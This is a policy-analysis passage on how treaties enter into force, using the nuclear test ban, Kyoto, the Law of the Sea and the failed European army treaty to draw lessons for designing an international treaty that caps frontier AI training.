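Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) reported a suspicion that Britain, Russia and China had insisted on the rule because they expected India to refuse. They could then sign, pause testing, and later resume it on the grounds that the treaty had never taken effect. The report conceded that this might sound far-fetched, and Britain's ratification in 1998 counts against it. Still, the rule has left Russia and China free of the treaty's full obligations for 30 years.

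A shorter list of required ratifications would not have brought the test ban into force, because six of the nine states whose ratifications are missing are among the eight that the nuclear powers insisted on. The other three, Egypt, Iran and North Korea, are on the list because of the broader formula.

### The odds of unanimous ratification

A treaty that requires ratification by every state on a long list may never enter into force, even if each state is likely to ratify. If 44 states each ratify independently with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them ratify is 0.95^44, or about 10 percent. If only three states are needed and each ratifies with probability 0.9, the chance is 73 percent.

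| States that must all ratify | If each has a 90% chance | If each has a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 86% |
| 6, as for the European army | 53% | 74% |
| 44, as for the test ban | 1% | 10% |

If a treaty needs 44 states to ratify it and each is 95 percent likely to do so, the chance that all 44 will is 10 percent. For an even chance, each state would have to be more than 98 percent likely to ratify. If the treaty could enter into force with any 40 of the 44, the chance at 95 percent each would rise to 93 percent. But the absent states might be the ones whose activity the treaty was meant to stop.

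States watch one another before deciding whether to ratify. *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice* (Johnson 2013) described an "after you" pattern among the states that had not ratified. China appeared to be waiting for the United States, India for both of them, and Pakistan for India. If three states each have a 90 percent chance of ratifying and decide independently, the chance of getting all three is 73 percent. If two of them simply copy the third, the chance rises to 90 percent, but if the third refuses, the other two do as well. If each state waits for another to go first, none of them may ratify, even if all are willing.

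Chinese officials told Johnson in 2012 that Beijing had considered ratifying first to encourage the US Senate. It decided against this because the Americans might take the concession for granted, leaving China with less leverage. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by having Washington and Beijing hand over their ratification documents on the same day. The Senate could give its consent beforehand, and the president could hold back the US document until China was ready.

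The rule also affects how likely states are to ratify. A state whose ratification is required can demand something in return, which gives it a reason to delay. In 1997 Acronym expected North Korea to use its place on the list to seek concessions from the United States.

### Choosing which states are essential

Other treaties have used many different starting conditions.

| Treaty | Ratifications required | Outcome |
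|---|---|---|
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, 1956 | 18, including three of five named states | In force after nine months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others | In force after 20 months |
| Law of the Sea Convention, 1982 | Any 60 | In force after 12 years |
| Agreement revising its seabed rules, 1994 | 40, including seven states with seabed mining investments | In force after two years |
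| Test ban, 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

The Law of the Sea's rule had the opposite weakness to the test ban's. No single country could block the convention, but it reached the 60 ratifications it needed almost entirely without the industrial states that could finance seabed mining. The negotiators of the 1994 agreement therefore required ratification by seven states with mining investments, but did not specify which ones.

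Of the international AI instruments compared in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), only the Council of Europe's AI convention is a binding treaty. It needs only five ratifications to enter into force, including three from the Council's own members. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but this does not count towards those three. A low threshold suits a convention on human rights, since a country can protect its own citizens whatever others do. A cap on frontier AI with the same threshold could enter into force without restraining any leading developer, if the five countries that ratified it had none.

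Negotiators could instead base the threshold on computing power. The middle-power blueprint attributes 75 percent of computing power to the United States, 15 percent to China and 5 percent to the EU. With an 80 percent threshold, the United States and the EU could bring the treaty into force without China. Any threshold above 85 percent would make China essential. At 90 percent, the United States and China could bring the treaty into force alone, and no third country could block it.

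A similar rule in the Kyoto Protocol left the treaty dependent on one country. The protocol needed 55 ratifications, including developed countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States, with 36 percent, refused to ratify in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which had 17 percent. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. For an AI agreement, shares of computing power would also be harder to measure than past emissions, and they could change before the agreement took effect.

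The draft superintelligence treaty sets no conditions for its entry into force, although treaties normally do so in their closing articles. A sensible rule would require ratification by the United States, China and the Netherlands, whose chipmaking machines the treaty would have to control. Taiwan's chip factories matter as much, but Taiwan could not easily join a treaty with China, so it would need a separate arrangement.

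An AI treaty should also include a way to break a deadlock over ratification. The states that have ratified the test ban may hold conferences to encourage the others, but FAS's *ARTICLE XIV* explains that these conferences cannot waive the requirement that all 44 listed states ratify. An AI treaty could let its ratifying states decide after two years, perhaps by a three-quarters vote, to bring it into force among themselves. Each legislature would have to know about this option when it voted, since some would approve a cap only if China were bound too.

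### Starting before everyone has ratified

States can also carry out some or all of a treaty before it enters into force, which lawyers call provisional application. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree in some other way. Unlike a political commitment, provisional application normally creates legal obligations for the states that accept it.

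Johnson proposed a fallback arrangement for the test-ban treaty. The states that had ratified would meet and adopt a protocol, and each could opt out. Governments that had only signed could opt in without asking their legislatures. The treaty's organisation could then carry out inspections among the participants. The proposal would achieve less today than in 2013, because Russia has since withdrawn its ratification. It would also leave out the United States and China unless they opted in.

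Legislators have good reason to be wary of provisional application. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, in 1994 but never ratified it. Arbitrators ruled that provisional application had bound Russia to the treaty, and in 2014 they ordered it to pay $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. A US president could provisionally apply rules on incident reports. A training cap would be harder to apply this way because of the 1961 law on arms limits and because no statute clearly lets a president stop a company's training run.

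If obligations were staged, a legislature would not have to accept everything at once. An appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a hypothetical sequence of four stages. In the first, the United States and China would issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips. In the second, they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. In the third, they would test inspection methods and negotiate limits. The limits would take effect only in the fourth stage, through a formal agreement.

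Senators would therefore know before they voted whether inspectors could do their job. But governments might stop after the easier early stages and present them as success. By December 2026 the United States and China had announced a dialogue and an incident channel, which cover only a small part of the first two stages. Meanwhile, AI keeps improving, so a limit that would have been adequate at the first stage may be too loose by the fourth.

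The third option is for a small group of countries to start and others to join later, as happened with Intelsat. The superintelligence treaty's drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A two-country treaty would therefore gain time but have to add members quickly. The drafters expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly every other country, with sanctions for those that resist. The test ban shows the risk of relying on pressure, since India called it an "unequal treaty" and still has not signed it.

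These methods can be combined so that each obligation starts when enough states have joined for it to work. Incident reporting could begin at signature, inspections after the United States and China ratify, and the cap after the main chip-producing countries join.

### The Western European Union

After the French Assembly dropped the European army in August 1954, governments found a replacement within two months. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, proposed expanding the Brussels Treaty, a 1948 defence pact between Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. West Germany and Italy would join it, and the expanded organisation would be called the Western European Union (WEU). West Germany would also enter NATO. The governments signed the agreements in Paris on 23 October.

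The WEU had a council of ministers but no common army or budget. Each member kept its own forces, and NATO commanded those assigned to it. West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and a WEU agency monitored armaments on the Continent. Britain promised to keep four divisions and an air force there, and not to withdraw them against the wishes of most of its partners. France and West Germany signed an agreement on the Saar the same day.

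The replacement therefore addressed the two French conditions from 1952, on Britain and the Saar, that the army treaty had not met. France also kept its own army. In return, deputies had to accept the German army that the Pleven Plan was meant to prevent. After rejecting part of the package, they approved it on 30 December by 287 votes to 260. West Germany joined NATO in May 1955.

The outcome was good for Western defence, since the Americans still got German soldiers, though later than planned. But it set back supranational government, because the federalists lost both the army and the political community that was supposed to follow.

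### Can the 1952 treaty still be ratified?

Some lawyers now argue that Europe can revive the army treaty, which four of its six signatories ratified. Federico Fabbrini and Franz Mayer, the senior jurists of the ALCIDE project, argue that those four ratifications remain valid because no state has explicitly revoked its consent. If they are right, the treaty could enter into force once France and Italy ratify it. The idea has attracted new interest in Italy.

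Robert Schütze disagrees in *Again, the European Defence Community Is Dead, Let It Rest in Peace* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), which is also the source here for Fabbrini and Mayer's views. He relies on Article 59 of the Vienna Convention, under which a later treaty between the same states on the same subject can end an earlier one. All six signatories joined the WEU in place of the army treaty, and they could not have applied both. Fabbrini and Mayer seem to think the WEU's closure in 2011 removed this obstacle, and they argue that states themselves decide whether a treaty is alive. Schütze answers that Italian enthusiasm cannot revive a treaty against the other signatories' wishes.

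Schütze has the stronger case on what the signatories intended in 1954, since they plainly meant the WEU to replace the army. But the Vienna Convention does not apply to treaties concluded before it took effect in 1980, so Schütze's argument works only if Article 59 reflects an older customary rule.

Even if the treaty could legally be revived, there would be serious practical obstacles. The treaty generally forbids national armies, while EU defence policy assumes that members have them. In 1968 Germany repealed the constitutional amendment that had made its membership possible. Schütze also objects that the revived army would operate under NATO, when many Europeans want more independence from the United States, and that the treaty's parliament would have little power. The European Parliament has proposed a defence union with some joint units alongside national armies, which would avoid these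 problems but require amending the EU treaties.

Negotiators of an AI treaty can prevent such a dispute with a one-sentence provision that ratifications lapse if the treaty has not entered into force within, say, five years. Otherwise a later government might try to bring into force a training limit based on the chips and methods of an earlier decade.

### A moratorium without a treaty in force

The test ban has achieved much of its purpose without entering into force. The United States last tested in 1992, France and China in 1996, and India and Pakistan in 1998. North Korea is the only country to have tested this century.

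The treaty's monitoring network also works. The signatories set up a commission in November 1996 to prepare for entry into force, and it has been building and running the stations since. When North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, signatories received an automatic analysis within two hours, based on data from more than 20 stations. By 2013 the network included 39 facilities in the United States, 32 in Russia and 12 in China, according to Johnson. The United States hosted its facilities even though the Senate had refused to approve the treaty.

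The main thing missing is on-site inspections, which cannot begin until the treaty is in force. Their absence matters for the American accusation about a Chinese test in 2020, which the seismic data cannot settle. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls for voluntary measures at the old test sites to show what is happening there. Campaigners proposed such measures in 2005, but some governments dismissed them as premature.

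The moratorium has come under more strain since October 2025, when Trump wrote that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" because other countries were testing. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, quickly denied that the United States planned to resume nuclear explosions, and it had not resumed them by September 2026. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reported that Russia also threatened to resume testing, and that both Russia and China deny the American accusations. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any test could set off others.

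Loss of funding is a less obvious threat. Acronym warned in 1997 that governments might stop funding the monitoring network if the treaty went too long without entering into force. In August 2026, The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that funding problems were threatening the network's work.

### Sea law without American membership

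The United States has kept many benefits of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea without joining it. It relies on the convention's navigation rules as customary law. In December 2023 it also announced the outer limits of its continental shelf, claiming about a million square kilometres of seabed beyond 200 miles from its coast. It based the claim on the convention's rules but, as a non-member, had not submitted it to the convention's expert commission for review.

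Deep-seabed mining has no such accepted fallback. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up licensing under a 1980 American law that covers the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. Within days, an American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine nodules in the Pacific. The International Seabed Authority's secretary-general and the Chinese government objected that nobody may mine there without the Authority's permission. The dispute does not extend to the United States' own continental shelf. *United States Seabed Mineral Activities* (Lathrop, 2026) distinguishes between mining activities partly by where they would take place.

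An outsider can also weaken the treaty for its members. The United States has made a non-binding agreement on seabed mining with Japan, which is a party to the convention. Evans and Brett (2026), in *Deep Sea Mining and the Logic of Contracting Around the Commons*, see the agreement as evidence that the Authority is vulnerable. If other members make similar agreements, the Authority could keep its legal powers but lose control of the mining.

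A similar split could develop in AI. If Congress rejected an international licensing body, the United States might set up its own licensing system and invite allies to recognise it. That would be safer than no licensing, but American officials would be judging American companies, and China would have little reason to trust the results.

### How a fallback makes rejection cheaper

A good fallback limits the damage if a treaty fails, but it also gives legislators a reason to vote no. In each of the three cases, the people who rejected or blocked the treaty could expect to keep much of what they wanted without it. French diplomats believed that Washington would accept German soldiers under another arrangement. Many Republicans who voted against the test ban wanted the moratorium to continue. Opponents of the Law of the Sea Convention argued that the Navy already had the rights it needed.

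A fallback can weaken support for a treaty, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a senator believes that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent with no agreement, 6 percent with a fallback and 2 percent with a treaty. The treaty would lower the risk by 8 percentage points if there were no fallback, but by only 4 if there were one. If the senator thinks the treaty must lower the risk by at least 5 points to justify its drawbacks, they would support it without a fallback and oppose it with one.

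Suppose the fallback reduces the treaty's chance of approval from 50 to 30 percent. The risk is 2 percent if the treaty is approved, 10 percent if it fails with no fallback, and 6 percent if it fails with one. The average risk is then 6 percent without the fallback and 4.8 percent with it, so the fallback is worth having even though it makes approval less likely. But if the treaty had an 80 percent chance without the fallback and still only 30 percent with it, the fallback would raise the average risk from 3.6 to 4.8 percent. With the 30 percent figure held fixed, the fallback reduces risk whenever the treaty's chance without it is below 65 percent. In December 2026, no training cap had close to a 65 percent chance in the US Senate.

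Negotiators can try to make the fallback less attractive than the treaty by withholding some benefits or setting an end date. The Chemical Weapons Convention's penalties on outsiders helped persuade the Senate to approve it. But the 1994 seabed agreement let the United States take part in the International Seabed Authority provisionally until November 1998, and losing that status did not move the Senate to act. The prospect of test ban inspections has not won over that treaty's opponents either. An end date or a withheld benefit works only if the people who can reject the treaty care about what they would lose. In AI, such a benefit would be hard to find for the United States, since it already has most of the leading companies and computing power.

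### What an AI fallback could contain

The most useful fallback would produce information and prepare for later limits, and governments would not claim that it had made AI safe. They could set up most of it before a legislature voted on the treaty, so that the work would continue if the legislature rejected it.

| Element | What it would do | Who could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Let governments warn each other of dangerous accidents | Either government, by staying silent |
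| Notice of large training runs | Tell the other side what is about to start | A government that withholds notice, or a company that hides a run from its own government |
| Chip and data centre declarations | Give inspectors a starting list | Anyone with undeclared chips |
| Technical secretariat | Collect satellite, power and sales data, and test inspection methods | Governments that stop paying |
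| Voluntary site visits | Help to settle accusations | A government that refuses access |
| Parallel pause | Stop training above an agreed size while the other side does the same | Either government, a leading company or a third country |

The secretariat would have the same role as the test ban's preparatory commission, giving a future treaty a working verification system on its first day. Voluntary visits should be included from the start, because the test ban's supporters are still asking for them after 30 years and because an accusation that nobody can check may end a moratorium even if it is false.

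A parallel pause would reduce the danger most directly, but it would be the easiest element to break. It would lack two advantages of the nuclear moratorium. Only governments conduct nuclear tests, whereas a single AI company could end a voluntary pause by resuming training, which would give its competitors a strong reason to follow. Seismometers around the world pick up most nuclear explosions, but a training run in an undeclared data centre might leave no trace that outsiders could recognise.

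The United States, the leading nuclear power, also gave up little by stopping its tests. It had conducted more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests and could maintain its weapons in other ways, so a general halt preserved its lead. In AI, the United States could lose its lead within months if it paused and China did not. Anyone who judges by the nuclear record will therefore probably overestimate how long an AI pause would last.

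Congress could make a pause harder to break by banning training runs above the agreed size. The ban would end automatically if the president certified that China had resumed such runs. This law would bind the companies and leave the president less freedom to abandon the pause on impulse. But it would need 60 votes in the Senate under the usual rules, and some senators who had just rejected a treaty would see the law as imposing the same limit.
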